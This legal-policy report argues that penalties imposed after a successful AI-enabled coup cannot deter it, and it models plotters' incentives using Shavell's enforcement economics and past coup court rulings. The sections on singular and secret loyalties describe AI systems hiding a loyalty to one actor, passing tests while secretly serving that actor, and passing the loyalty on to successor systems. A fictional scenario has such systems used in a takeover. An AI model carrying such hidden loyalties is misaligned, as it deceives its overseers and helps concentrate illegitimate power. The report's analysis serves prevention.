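# Why liability after the fact cannot deter a successful AI-enabled seizure of power

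## The argument and the terms it needs

Deterrence, in law, means discouraging an act by threatening a penalty for it. The threat of a fine can deter a driver from speeding, and the threat of a lawsuit by an injured worker can deter a factory owner from skimping on maintenance. Lawyers call such penalties *ex post* ("from afterwards"), in contrast to *ex ante* rules, which apply beforehand. In this report, ex post liability means any civil or criminal penalty that a court or agency imposes because a harm has already happened, such as damages after a car crash or a prison sentence for murder.

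A penalty imposed after the fact deters people while they are still deciding whether to act. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) make this point about tort law, the body of law under which people sue over injuries, in *Mapping AI Policy*, a guide for lawmakers. Damages compensate the victim, and the prospect of paying them gives companies a reason to prevent the injury. Much of the legal system relies on this mechanism, and it works tolerably well for most harms.

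A seizure of power, such as a military coup, is an unusual offence because an offender who succeeds ends up running the state that was supposed to punish them. The Elizabethan courtier John Harington wrote in an epigram that treason never prospers, because once it does, nobody dares call it treason. This matters more now because some researchers expect advanced AI to let a handful of people, or even one person, take over a country without the soldiers and officials whose help a coup has always needed.

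### Four steps

Written out, the argument runs like this:

1. A threatened penalty deters only if somebody is able and willing to impose it.
2. Whoever completes a seizure of power controls the people who would impose it: judges, prosecutors, police and regulators.
3. So the penalty for a successful seizure has no force as a deterrent.
4. So law that is meant to stop seizures of power must act before one succeeds, on the means.

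Step 1 is close to how one school of legal philosophy defines law. John Austin, a nineteenth-century English jurist, understood laws as commands backed by a threat of punishment from someone able to carry it out. The step doesn't depend on that theory. Many people obey the law out of habit or conviction, but the argument concerns only those who would take power if they expected to get away with it.

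Economists make the same point in terms of effectiveness. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, says that the effect of a sanction depends on how likely the state is to apply it and on how large it can feasibly be. In his examples of failure, someone pollutes a reservoir and nobody can find out who, or a firm with few assets threatens a harm it could never pay for. The state is intact in both cases, but it can't identify the offender or collect enough money. After a successful seizure of power, everyone knows who did it, and the culprit may be extremely rich, but there is no longer an enforcer who does not answer to the offender. Shavell's analysis assumes that such an enforcer exists.

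Step 2 is an empirical claim, and how well it holds depends on how power is seized. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought Institute for AI Strategy, describes the two main routes in an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk (*Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, 2025). In a military coup, officers take key buildings and announce that they have won. Davidson draws on the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who argues that such a coup succeeds by creating a shared expectation of success. Soldiers want to be on the winning side, and once the armed forces seem to have decided who has won, the rest of society has little reason to resist. On this account, the new rulers need not defeat the judges and police one by one.

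The second route is the self-coup, in which someone who already holds lawful office removes the checks on it. The leader fills the judiciary and the legislature with loyalists and changes the law to centralise power, so control over the enforcers comes before the takeover is complete and helps to complete it. Davidson's example is Venezuela, a fairly healthy democracy in the mid-twentieth century that most observers regarded as authoritarian by 2020, with no obvious date on which it changed. In a self-coup, the penalty may therefore lose its force well before observers agree that a seizure has taken place.

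AI might create another route to the same control. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) considers a future in which AI agents both enforce the law and help to write it, and warns that this could give unprecedented legal power to the people who control the agents. A company could direct its agents to enforce some laws and ignore others, and would then hold much of the power that step 2 describes without having packed the courts.

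Step 3 holds only to the extent that step 2 does, because a usurper who controls most but not all of the courts, or who expects to fall from power in five years, still has reason to fear the law. Step 4 needs more support than it first appears to. A critic could grant that success goes unpunished and still hold that fear of failure is enough to deter, in which case the law need not change. The critic could also doubt that lawmakers can identify the dangerous means in advance. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that preventive rules require someone to predict the harm and can easily cover too much, especially with a technology that has as many uses as AI.

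### Where the argument comes from

Nobody appears to have published all four steps together. Step 1 and the vocabulary for step 4 come from the economics of law enforcement. Recent work on AI-enabled coups gives reason to think that step 2 could soon matter in countries where coups have been very rare.

*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) is the nearest legal statement of this argument, though its subject is slightly different. It discusses a proposal to build AI systems that obey the law. According to its summary, the proposal is based on the view that lawsuits and fines will often fall short in high-stakes settings, where violations are hard to detect and immunities (rules that shield certain defendants, often officials, from suit) limit redress. Developers would therefore build legal compliance into a system and verify it before release, and high-risk uses, above all governmental ones,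 would require certification before deployment. The conclusion is much the same as step 4, but the reasons differ. Immunity resembles step 2 on a small scale, since it puts one defendant beyond the reach of a court that still exists, whereas a completed seizure puts the offender beyond the reach of every court in the country.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a long report by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, comes close to step 4 without arguing from penalties. The report calls for safeguards to be in place by the time AI can meaningfully help with a coup, and warns that the relevant capabilities could arrive before good rules do. It also acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards on the way to power. This is awkward for step 4, because the rules meant to solve the problem in step 2 could face the same problem before the leader has taken power.

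### Three times at which law can intervene

"Before" and "after" are too coarse for what follows. Shavell's *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement* (1993) distinguishes three times at which the state can step in.

The earliest stage of intervention is before anyone commits the act, usually by making the act impossible. The standard example is a fence around a reservoir, which keeps polluters out whether or not they fear a fine. Refusing a nuclear plant permission to operate is another example.

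The state can also step in after the act, whether or not harm follows. Shavell calls a penalty of this kind an act-based sanction. For example, if a safety regulation requires hotels to install sprinklers and one opens without them, the regulator fines the owner even if there is never a fire. Punishing someone who shoots at another person and misses works the same way.

Last, the state can wait until harm has occurred. In tort law, for example, a passer-by injured by an object falling from a crane can sue. A penalty triggered by harm is a harm-based sanction, and ex post liability consists of sanctions of this type.

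A precondition rule is a legal rule on the means or steps that make a seizure of power possible, and it applies whether or not anyone attempts one. Such a rule can work at either of the two earlier times. A technical lock that stops one official from commanding a whole fleet of armed drones is a fence. A fine for a company that refuses an inspection is more like the sprinkler case. The fine is still a punishment, but the doubt about punishment was over who would be left to impose it, and here the regulator and the courts behind it are still independent.

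Shavell models a person committing a single act, but he notes that real conduct often comes in sequences, such as brandishing a gun and then firing it. A response to the brandishing may therefore count as prevention of the shooting. A plan to take over a country involves a long chain of such acts, and a rule against an early one is both a sanction for that step and a barrier to the later ones.

Shavell thinks later intervention is more attractive when the state knows little about how dangerous an act is, because harm is itself evidence of danger. If officials cannot tell which gun owners will threaten someone, it may be wiser to punish those who brandish a weapon than to ban carrying one. Early intervention can also cost too much. A police officer in every passenger seat would prevent a lot of bad driving, but at an absurd price. Earlier intervention is more attractive when sanctions are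 ineffective, and Shavell explains safety regulation largely by the fact that a theatre fire or a reactor accident can do far more damage than the owner could ever pay for. Curl and Rozenshtein add that prevention is worth more when a harm is hard to reverse or moves so quickly that remedies come too late. A seizure of power is hard to reverse and may also move too quickly for remedies. Forethought thinks that coup leaders with advanced AI could stay in power indefinitely.

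### What makes a seizure of power AI-enabled

In an AI-enabled seizure of power, one person or a small group takes illegitimate control of a state, using AI systems to do work that once needed many human supporters. This definition follows Forethought, which uses the phrase "AI-enabled coup" and calls such an act "wholly illegitimate". Forethought thinks the most likely perpetrators are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects. Its concern is AI that outperforms top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. In April 2025, it considered such AI far beyond the systems then available.

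The definition excludes some related cases. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how companies use AI systems internally before or without releasing them, distinguishes intentional from unintentional seizures of power. In an unintentional seizure, a government comes to depend on a company's AI for critical operations, and political power gradually shifts to the company without anyone having planned it. Threatening punishment does not help there because nobody is plotting. The primer also counts the AI system itself among the possible conspirators. The argument about penalties covers only people who decide to take power and could, in principle, be deterred by the prospect of prison.

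Forethought names three developments that would raise the risk, even in stable democracies.

An AI system has singular loyalty if it is built to obey one person or a small group even when that means breaking the law. Today, even dictators depend on soldiers and civil servants who might refuse an order, and a workforce of singularly loyal AI systems would remove that dependence.

A secret loyalty is an AI system's hidden disposition to serve one actor's interests. A system with such a loyalty would behave well in tests while secretly working for that actor, and it could pass the loyalty on to its successors if it helped build them.

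Exclusive access means that only a few people can use the most capable AI systems. Company executives or senior officials might reserve those systems for themselves on security grounds, and then use them to plan, persuade or hack better than anyone else could.

The three reinforce one another. For instance, an executive with exclusive access could use it to plant secret loyalties that outsiders lack the skill to find.

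### Three penalties behind one slogan

The claim that liability cannot deter a seizure of power covers three penalties that would fall at different times. One of Forethought's fictional scenarios helps to distinguish them. In 2030 the US government puts all frontier AI development under one project and appoints a Dr Nathan Reeves to lead it. Reeves replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, then orders them to build a hidden loyalty to himself into every later system. The military unknowingly deploys drones and tanks with this loyalty built in. When the President tries to escalate a conflict abroad, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

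The first penalty is for a completed seizure. Once Reeves has won, a treason charge needs a prosecutor willing to bring it and a court able to hold him, in a capital that his robots occupy. The argument targets this penalty first, and steps 1 to 3 address no other.

Now suppose that enough of the robots fail to respond, and loyal officers arrest Reeves that evening. The old courts are still sitting and can impose any sentence the law allows. Criminal law generally punishes attempts, and Shavell explains that penalties for success alone would deter too little. Ordinarily, though, the completed crime carries the heavier sentence, as murder does compared with attempted murder. A seizure of power reverses this order, because the law can punish the offender only if the attempt fails. How much that deters depends on how likely the plotter thinks success is, which the next section discusses.

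The third penalty would have applied much earlier, on the day Reeves ordered the hidden loyalty. At that point he commands no army and the courts are independent, so a credible enforcer exists. If a law forbids the insertion itself, a prosecutor does not have to prove that he meant to take over the country. But there may be no such law. Forethought lists inserting secret loyalties among the acts that could enable a coup without being technically illegal, and Davidson told AXRP that under current law it might also be completely legal to program military robots to follow the head of state's instructions.

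## How a threatened penalty enters a plotter's calculation

Economists who study law enforcement usually assume that someone considering a crime weighs the benefit against the likely punishment. In *Economic Analysis of Public Law Enforcement and Criminal Law*, Shavell (2003) says that a risk-neutral person, who cares only about the average result, will commit the act if the benefit exceeds the expected sanction. The expected sanction is the penalty multiplied by the chance of suffering it. A $1,000 fine that falls on one offender in five has an expected value of $200, so it won't stop a risk-neutral person who stands to gain $300.

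For a seizure of power, the rule needs one change, because a plotter who succeeds escapes the penalty. The following model, made for this report with invented numbers, illustrates which quantities matter. It cannot be used to estimate how likely a coup is.

### The basic calculation

Suppose someone is considering a seizure of power that would succeed with probability p. Holding power is worth W to the plotter. If the plot fails, the state catches and convicts the plotter with probability q and imposes a sanction S. W and S are on the same scale, so if S is twice W, the punishment is twice as bad for the plotter as holding power is good. Doing nothing is worth zero. Assume for now that a successful plotter never faces punishment.

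The plot has an expected gain of pW and an expected penalty of (1 − p)qS, so a risk-neutral plotter goes ahead if

pW > (1 − p)qS

The sanction needed to deter the plotter is therefore

S = pW / ((1 − p)q)

The term p/(1 − p) is the odds of success, which grow without limit as p approaches 1. With W at 100 and q at 0.8, the results are:

| Chance of success (p) | Chance of punishment, (1 − p)q | Sanction needed |
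|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 125 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 1,125 |
| 0.99 | 0.008 | 12,375 |

If a plotter faces a penalty only when the plot fails, and the plot has a 50% chance of success, a penalty that slightly outweighs the value of gaining power is enough to deter them. At a 90% chance of success the penalty must be nine times as large, and at 99% it must be 99 times as large.

A state can threaten a plotter only up to the sanction ceiling, which is the most it can make a person lose, such as all their wealth, their liberty or their life. Suppose gaining power is worth 100 to a plotter and the ceiling is 200, so that losing everything is twice as bad as gaining power is good. If the state catches 80% of failed plotters, the threat works only while 100p is less than 160(1 − p), where p is the plot's chance of success. The threat therefore fails once p is above about 0.62. Catching every failed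 plotter would raise that limit only to about 0.67.

A footnote by Shavell helps explain why a plotter's odds of success matter so much. A firm that dumps waste in a river saves the cost of hauling it away whether or not the waste does any harm, whereas someone who throws a rock to break a window gains only if the window breaks. If the law punishes the rock thrower only for broken windows, the gain and the penalty arrive together, so any penalty larger than the gain will deter, however good the thrower's aim. A plotter also gains only by succeeding but is punished only for failing, so a better plan both raises the expected gain and lowers the expected penalty.

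With the sanction at 200, increasing the chance of success, p, from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the expected gain from 50 to 90 and cuts the expected penalty from 80 to 16. The plot's expected value rises from −30 to 74. Each extra percentage point of success is worth 2.6 to the plotter, and 1.6 of that comes from a smaller risk of punishment. So a heavy penalty for failure discourages some people from starting, but gives those who do start a stronger reason to be thorough.

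### Punishment after success

It is too strong to assume that successful plotters never face punishment, since some rulers fall and then stand trial. Let r be the chance that this happens, and let d be a discount for the fact that a penalty many years away weighs less than one next month. The plot is then worth

p(W − rdS) − (1 − p)qS

With p at 0.9 and S at 200 again, r at 0.3 and d at 0.5, the prospect of a late trial takes 30 off the value of power. This lowers the plot's value from 74 to 47, so it is still worth attempting. Deterrence now fails when p exceeds about 0.70, up from about 0.62. Raising the chance of a late trial, r, would by itself deter a plotter with a 0.9 chance of success only if r reached about 0.82. The next section covers how often usurpers face trial.

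### Punishing a step on the way

Now suppose that the plot needs a preparatory step, such as planting a secret loyalty in a military AI system, and that a precondition rule forbids the step itself. The authorities detect the step with chance c. If they do, the plot ends and the plotter suffers a penalty T. If they don't, the plot goes on and is worth 74, as it was before late trials came in. The whole venture is worth

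(1 − c) · 74 − cT

If the chance of detection is 50% and T is 100, this comes to −13. So half the maximum penalty, applied to one early step, deters a plot that the maximum penalty for treason could not deter.

The plotter breaks even when the chance of detection, c, equals 74/(74 + T), which is about 0.43 for a T of 100 and 0.27 for a T of 200. The two kinds of threat also reinforce each other. A plotter who expects a late trial as well values the plot at only 47, which lowers the break-even chances of detection to about 0.32 and 0.19.

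The early penalty is a better deterrent when success is likely, because it reaches the plotter while the courts still work. As p approaches 1, the sanction for a failed coup would have to grow without limit to deter the plotter, but the plot can never be worth more than W. Even if success were certain, a T of 200 would deter the plotter as long as the chance of detection was above one third.

Detection also stops plots directly. If a plotter ignores the threatened penalty and makes an attempt when c is 0.5, the chance of a takeover still falls from 0.9 to 0.45.

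Precondition rules deter a plotter only if someone checks for violations. If the chance of detection, c, is 0.1, even a penalty T of 200 leaves the venture worth about 47, and the plotter goes ahead. A ban that nobody checks does little more than a treason law that nobody will be left to enforce. The case for precondition rules therefore rests more on detection than on the size of the penalty. But c may fall as the plot's chance of success, p, rises, because the skills that make a plot likely to succeed may also make it easier to hide. A plotter who outranks the inspectors might get c close to zero.

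Several weak checks can sometimes deter a plot as well as one strong check. If a plot needs three forbidden steps and the authorities have a 0.2 chance of catching each, the chance that they catch at least one is about 0.49. With T at 100, the plot is then worth about −11. This only works if the checks are independent. If the same compliant inspector signs off all three steps, the chance of detection falls back to 0.2 and the plot is worth 39.

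People inside organisations often know about violations, and Shavell thinks the state could make greater use of financial rewards for those who report them. He has ordinary lawbreaking in mind, but his suggestion also bears on c. If a plot needs engineers to carry out its early steps, an insider may know what an outside inspector would miss.

### Sanctions for acts, attempts and harm

The advantage of early penalties is an old result in the economics of law and isn't specific to coups. In Shavell's example, an act gives the actor a benefit of 50 and has a 10 percent chance of causing a harm of 1,000. The expected harm of 100 exceeds the benefit, so the act is undesirable. A sanction imposed only when harm occurs would apply one time in ten, so it deters the actor only if they have assets of at least 500 to lose, since 10 percent of 500 is 50. If the state instead always imposes a sanction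 of 100 for the act itself, assets of 50 are enough.

In that example, the harm-based sanction is weak because harm is rare. With a coup, the harm may be very likely, but the sanction is still weak because the state can't enforce it once the coup succeeds. In both cases, the remedy is to penalize something that happens more reliably and early enough for the state to act on it.

Act-based sanctions require more information than harm-based ones. A court that fines a firm for harm done needs to know only how large the harm was. To set the right penalty for a risky act, it must estimate the size of a harm that may never have happened and, as Shavell points out, how likely the act was to cause it. For a hidden loyalty in an AI system, both estimates would be guesswork. That matters less if the aim is simply to stop the act, because a ban doesn't require the state to balance the penalty against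 the benefit. But the ban must then cover only acts that are clearly not worth allowing.

Punishing attempts is the most familiar use of the idea. Shavell (1990), in *Deterrence and the Punishment of Attempts*, argues that it raises the chance of a sanction at a lower cost than prosecuting more of those who do harm. He counts any act that could cause harm as an attempt, a broader definition than the criminal law's, and would set the sanction by the size of the potential harm and the dangerousness of the act. When a court has imperfect information, he would have it find out how likely the attempt was to succeed.

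That reasoning works poorly for coups. Sentencing by the chance of success would rightly give the most dangerous plots the heaviest sentences, but those plotters are the least likely to be tried. In the model, a plotter with a 0.9 chance of success has only a 0.08 chance of being sentenced.

Shavell observes that someone the police discover at a very early stage of an attempt might well face no sanction, because society tends not to punish acts with too little expected harm. In the model, T may therefore be zero for exactly the early steps at which a penalty would be most useful.

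### A seized court and an insolvent defendant

The best-known case in which liability fails is the "judgment-proof" defendant, who cannot pay the full court award. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, describes an injurer with $30,000 in assets, who will treat an accident that creates $100,000 of liability the same as one that creates $30,000. Such people and firms therefore do too much of the dangerous activity and take too little care. An electricity company with assets of $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because the company can lose only the $100 million.

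Neither a usurper nor an insolvent defendant expects to bear the full cost of the offense, but for different reasons. Insolvency limits the size of the penalty, so a defendant with $30,000 to lose still has that much reason to be careful. In Shavell's model, care rises with assets once they are above some low level. A usurper who has seized the courts faces no chance of a penalty, however much they own.

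*Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, notes that writers on accidents have used "judgment proof" and "disappearing defendant" as synonyms, and proposes to separate insolvency from the failure to catch the injurer. A usurper is more like the disappearing defendant, except that the independent court disappears rather than the defendant.

Insolvency also usually exists before the accident, so a regulator can look for it in a firm's accounts, whereas a usurper gains immunity through the crime itself. A regulator cannot tell from a plotter's accounts who is about to control the judges, and the plotter can make immunity more likely by planning better. A plotter who fears punishment only for failure takes great care, while the injurer in Shavell's model takes too little.

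Shavell discusses several remedies for the judgment-proof problem, and most of them fail for a seizure of power. One is compulsory liability insurance, which makes the injurer pay for risk in advance through premiums. An insurer has no reason to charge for a harm that no court will order it to compensate, so the premium would not reflect a successful coup. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) explains that, even for ordinary firms, insurance requirements tend to improve incentives when insurers can observe how careful a client is and to dilute them otherwise. Minimum asset requirements, another remedy, are irrelevant because the people best placed to seize power with AI may be very rich.

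Imprisonment is the usual penalty for a defendant who cannot pay, but it requires a jailer whom the defendant does not control. Extending liability to third parties works better before a takeover. Employers can be liable for what their employees do, and courts sometimes hold shareholders liable for their company's wrongs. If a company were liable for an executive who planted secret loyalties in its AI systems, it would have a reason to watch its executives, provided that it could control them and had assets of its own at stake. After a takeover, the company would have no more power over the executive than anyone else.

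Of the remedies, direct regulation transfers best to AI. It requires a party to take certain steps to reduce risk before it may engage in an activity, so it doesn't depend on collecting anything later. Shavell notes that its value depends on the authority's ability to devise appropriate rules. This constraint applies to AI at least as much as to nuclear plants.

### Choosing between liability and regulation

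Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) gives four factors that determine whether society should rely on lawsuits or on rules: whether the authorities or private parties know more about the risk, whether those who cause harm could pay for it, whether they would be sued at all, and how much each system costs to run. Shavell uses these factors to explain why the law relies mainly on liability for typical accidents but directly regulates many health and environmental hazards.

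Two of the four factors favour rules over liability for a seizure of power. A successful usurper would not face a suit, and no usurper could pay for the loss of a country's constitution. The other two support rules less clearly. A plotter knows far more about the plot than any regulator does, and ordinarily the better-informed party should make the decisions and bear the consequences. That reason for preferring liability fails when the better-informed party is planning the harm. The regulator's ignorance still matters, because it makes it hard to tell a plotter from an ordinary company that wants to keep its research private.

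Liability also costs less to administer than regulation, because courts get involved only when something has gone wrong, while rules apply to everyone, nearly all of whom are innocent. Shavell describes how safety regulators keep this burden manageable. They require hotels to have sprinklers, which are plainly worthwhile and easy to check, but generally don't regulate how much wood the owner stores in the basement. A precondition rule on AI would probably need the same restraint. It could target things an inspector can verify, such as who holds the credentials to a system, rather than the intentions behind its use.

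Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) gives some guidance on how to combine the two approaches. In its model, parties differ in how much harm they might do. Each knows its own risk, but the regulator knows only how risks are spread across all parties, so it must set a single standard. With regulation alone, the best standard suits the average party, so low-risk parties take more care than they should and high-risk parties take less. Under liability, care varies with risk, but it falls short whenever the injurer might escape a suit or be unable to pay.

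The best policy depends on how badly liability is weakened. If a suit is certain and assets are ample, liability alone is enough. If liability is somewhat weakened, combining it with regulation is best, because the threat of liability gives high-risk parties a reason to do more than the regulatory standard requires, which allows the standard to be lower. If the chance of a suit or the level of assets is low enough, regulation alone is best, and adding liability achieves nothing.

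Shavell's model concerns accidents, which nobody intends, so it applies only loosely to coups. Still, punishment for a completed seizure looks like the model's last case, in which the chance of a suit is too low for liability to add anything. Failed attempts and early steps are more like the middle case, because the courts still function and liability and regulation both help deter. That is a reason to keep treason law and add precondition rules to it.

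If the most dangerous actors are a handful of people at a few companies or in government, a rule fitted to the average developer would burden many harmless developers and still be too lenient on the few dangerous ones.

### Where the assumptions are weakest

The model's plotter is well informed and cares only about the average outcome. Real plotters may differ in ways that make punishment a stronger or weaker deterrent than the model implies.

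Risk aversion probably makes legal penalties a stronger deterrent. Shavell notes that a risk-averse person fears a 20 percent chance of losing $1,000 more than a 40 percent chance of losing $500, although the expected loss is the same. A confident plotter faces a severe but unlikely penalty, which would deter a risk-averse person at odds that a risk-neutral one would accept. This effect may be limited, because few risk-averse people are likely to plot coups.

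Accomplices also make deterrence easier. The leader of a plot may value success at 100, while a subordinate might value it at only 10 and face the same sanction of 200. At a 0.9 chance of success, the subordinate expects to lose 7 by joining, and would join only if the chance were above about 0.94. A plot that needs many such people can fail for lack of recruits even when its leader is eager, which is one reason it matters whether AI systems can replace them.

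A plotter who overestimates the chance of success is harder to deter. Suppose a plot has a 0.5 chance of success and, with S at 200, is worth −30. If its leader believes the chance is 0.9, the plot seems to be worth 74, and the leader goes ahead. There is some reason to expect this error among those who act, even if most people judge their chances well, because people who overestimate the odds are more likely to try. *Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) treats imperfect knowledge of the probability and size of sanctions as a separate topic, but a plotter can also misjudge the chance of winning, which has no counterpart in the simple case of a fine. An overconfident plotter may underestimate the chance of detection as well, so the threat attached to a precondition rule may fail too, although detection itself still works.

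Ideological plotters are even harder to deter. Someone who believes that seizing power will save the nation may value it at 1,000. With the sanction ceiling at 200, the threat of punishment for failure deters that person only if p is below about 0.14. At a 0.9 chance of success, a precondition rule with a T of 200 would need a 0.82 chance of detection to deter. For a plotter who welcomes martyrdom, S is close to zero. Precondition rules stop people like these mainly by catching them or making the step impossible, and hardly at all by frightening them. For most people, morality helps to deter. Shavell points out that loss of reputation and guilt over breaking a moral norm reduce the need for legal sanctions. A leader who expects prosecution on leaving office is harder to deter, because doing nothing is worth less than zero.

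It is also hard for the state to judge what power is worth to a plotter, much harder than estimating a sum of money. Shavell warns against sanctions that merely cancel an offender's gain, because a small underestimate leaves the offender with a profit. If the gain is $1,000 and a court estimates it at $950, the offender is still $50 ahead.

Finally, p may be unknown. That alone makes no difference to a risk-neutral plotter, who cares only about the average. Suppose the chance of success is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.9. With S at 200, the plot is worth −82 in the first case and 74 in the second, or −4 on average, so the plotter holds back. But if the plotter can first find out which is true, by rehearsing the plan or quietly testing part of it, and can drop the plan if the chance is 0.3, the prospect is worth 37. Uncertainty therefore deters only plotters who can't investigate. A law that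 punishes nothing until the attempt begins lets them investigate without risking punishment, while a rule against the early steps can make the rehearsal itself dangerous.

The state also doesn't know p, the plot's chance of success, so it can't calculate the sanction it needs. If p is above about 0.62, no available sanction would be enough. The state is more likely to learn c, the chance that inspectors detect a violation, because it can plant violations and count how many its inspectors find.

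## What happens to courts and penalties after a seizure succeeds

A plotter who is confident of winning has little to fear from the penalty for failure. Treason law can deter such a person only through r, the chance of standing trial after a success. If r is high, step 2 of the argument is wrong, or at least overstated. This can be tested against many past coups. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* (Zhu 2024), a doctoral thesis on how rulers gain and lose power irregularly, uses a dataset of 491 coup attempts since 1950, about half of which succeeded.

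### Judges who stay and judges who go

Usurpers rarely close the courts. Mahmud (1994), in *Jurisprudence of Successful Treason*, surveyed the known rulings on coups by common-law courts in former colonies, covering eleven territories between 1958 and 1989. In each case, the coup removed the government and legislature but left the judiciary in place. New rulers typically announced that ordinary law would stay in force. They often let judges consider whether the takeover was lawful, even after issuing decrees that forbade the question, because approval from the old order's judges made them look more legitimate. The courts validated every usurper still in power, with one exception.

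Judges therefore have something to bargain with, but they can't enforce a ruling against the people who command the army. Southern Rhodesia's chief justice admitted this in January 1968, a little over two years after its white minority government illegally declared independence from Britain. In his view, the court existed only because that government allowed it to continue and let officials enforce its judgments. That year the Privy Council in London, the final court of appeal for British colonies, ruled against the government's detention orders. The Rhodesian courts declined to follow the ruling, and the government ignored it.

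Nigeria was the exception. On 24 April 1970 its Supreme Court struck down a military decree that had confiscated the assets of named officials and barred the courts from reviewing the process. The judges reasoned that surviving ministers had invited the army to form an interim government in 1966, so the constitution still bound that government. Fifteen days later the regime issued a new decree, which declared that a revolution had abolished the old legal order and that any judgment against a decree was void. The court deferred to the regime in a later case.

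Other rulers remove judges directly. On the day it took power in March 1976, Argentina's junta dismissed the Supreme Court and the attorney general. Removing the chief prosecutor matters as much as removing the judges, because no criminal case reaches a court unless somebody brings it.

In 1981 Pakistan's military government put its own acts beyond judicial review and required senior judges to swear loyalty to the new arrangement, but invited only some of them to do so. Nineteen judges lost their posts, either because they refused or because they were not invited. One was the chief justice who had written the judgment upholding the regime four years earlier.

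New rulers can also turn the courts on the people they overthrew. Sixteen days after Turkey's coup of May 1960, the junta passed a law creating a special court to try members of the ousted government. The trials led to the execution of the former prime minister, Adnan Menderes, and two of his ministers. Step 2 understates the change, because a successful plotter also gains the power to punish rivals.

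### How a successful coup becomes lawful

Judges who validate a coup need a legal reason, and many have found one in the work of the Austrian legal philosopher Hans Kelsen. Kelsen wanted to explain what makes a legal rule valid. A parking rule is valid because a statute authorises it, and the statute is valid because the constitution authorises it. Nothing authorises the constitution, so Kelsen held that lawyers presuppose it is binding. He called this presupposition the basic norm, or *Grundnorm*.

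Lawyers presuppose that a constitution is binding only if people by and large obey the legal order based on it. If revolutionaries overthrow the constitution and most people comply with the new rulers, the new legal order replaces the old one as valid law. If the revolutionaries fail, the old constitution still applies and they have committed treason.

Pakistan's Supreme Court turned this theory into a legal rule in *State v. Dosso* (1958). On 7 October 1958, a few months before an election that threatened the ruling elite, President Iskandar Mirza scrapped the constitution, dissolved the assemblies and declared martial law. The court was hearing four criminal appeals that depended on rights in the old constitution. It held that the coup had succeeded and was therefore a source of law, so those rights no longer existed unless the new rulers granted them. The judges ruled only twenty days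 after the coup and cited no evidence that it had succeeded. Almost at once, General Ayub Khan, the army chief whom Mirza had put in charge of martial law, forced Mirza out.

According to Raza, in *On the Disruption of Post-colonial Constitutional Order*, litigants and judges in several post-colonial states drew on the theory behind *Dosso* over the next five decades. In 1966 Uganda's High Court called the theory "irresistible and unassailable" after the prime minister, Milton Obote, had taken full power with military support. The judges' evidence that people accepted the new constitution consisted of sworn statements from government officials. In 1981 the Seychelles Court of Appeal found a four-year-old regime lawful and backdated its legality to the start.

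The doctrine that a successful coup becomes lawful makes the argument about deterrence stronger than step 2 alone would. Under that doctrine, even an honest prosecutor who was still in office would have no offence to prosecute.

Mahmud thinks the courts misused Kelsen, who was describing how lawyers think about legal systems and offered judges no rule for deciding cases. Coups also tend to change who governs while leaving most of the law in place, which makes it odd to treat each one as a new legal order. Mahmud thinks judges should refuse to rule on whether a coup is valid, on the ground that the question is political. That would deny usurpers a court's approval and might let the judges keep their jobs, but it would not expose anyone to a penalty.

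Pakistan's Supreme Court overruled *Dosso* in *Asma Jilani v. Government of Punjab* (1972). It held that General Yahya Khan, who had taken over from Ayub in 1969 and scrapped another constitution, had usurped power illegally, and that seizing power successfully does not give anyone the authority to make law. Justice Yaqub Ali wrote that a usurper may silence the courts for a while, but that the state should try him for treason when "the coercive apparatus falls from the hands of the usurper". He thought nothing else would deter future usurpers.

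Yahya had already fallen by then. His government had lost a civil war and the territory that became Bangladesh. In December 1971 the military handed power to the party that had won the election in what remained of the country. The judges could condemn Yahya without risking their posts, but they couldn't undo his rule, because the new government owed its authority to elections he had organised. The court therefore condoned many of his regime's acts, including any that tended to promote "the good of the people". The state never tried Yahya for treason.

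*Jilani* did affect how the next usurper took power. The 1973 constitution made subverting it treason, so when General Zia ul-Haq seized power in July 1977, he announced that he had not abrogated the constitution and was only holding parts of it "in abeyance". The Supreme Court agreed to hear a challenge to the detention of the deposed prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, and within two days the regime removed the chief justice, by then Yaqub Ali.

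The remaining judges refused to bring back *Dosso* but still upheld Zia's takeover. They held that necessity justified a temporary departure from the constitution, and they let Zia amend it, relying partly on the "good of the people" category from *Jilani*. Martial law lasted more than eight years.

General Pervez Musharraf took power in 1999, demanded a new oath from the judges, and in 2000 won a ruling that necessity justified his coup too. Parliament closed the gap only in 2010, when it amended the treason article to cover holding the constitution in abeyance and barred the courts from validating treason. By then Pakistan had had a leading precedent against usurpers for 38 years, and in that time its highest court had approved two generals' seizures of power.

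### Amnesties that rulers write for themselves

A ruler who expects to give up power one day can try to arrange immunity beforehand. According to a United Nations Development Programme publication (UNDP, 2014), every Latin American dictatorship decreed an amnesty for itself.

Chile's amnesty is the best known. General Augusto Pinochet's junta took power on 11 September 1973 and issued the amnesty, Decree Law 2191, on 18 April 1978. The generals justified the decree in its preamble (*Ley de Amnistía*, 1978) by citing the calm the country now enjoyed and an ethical duty to leave old hatreds behind. The junta's justice minister later recalled drafting and signing the text in a legal opinion, *Informe en Derecho*.

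Chile's amnesty covered crimes committed between the 1973 coup and 10 March 1978, unless the person was already on trial or had been convicted. It also covered people whom military courts had convicted since the coup, which could include opponents of the junta. Amnesty International (2021) notes that the amnesty excluded the abduction of children and the murders of Orlando Letelier, a former foreign minister, and Ronni Moffitt, a US citizen, both killed by a car bomb in Washington in 1976. Some military courts immediately began closing cases without investigating them, and human rights lawyers and some judges fought this for years.

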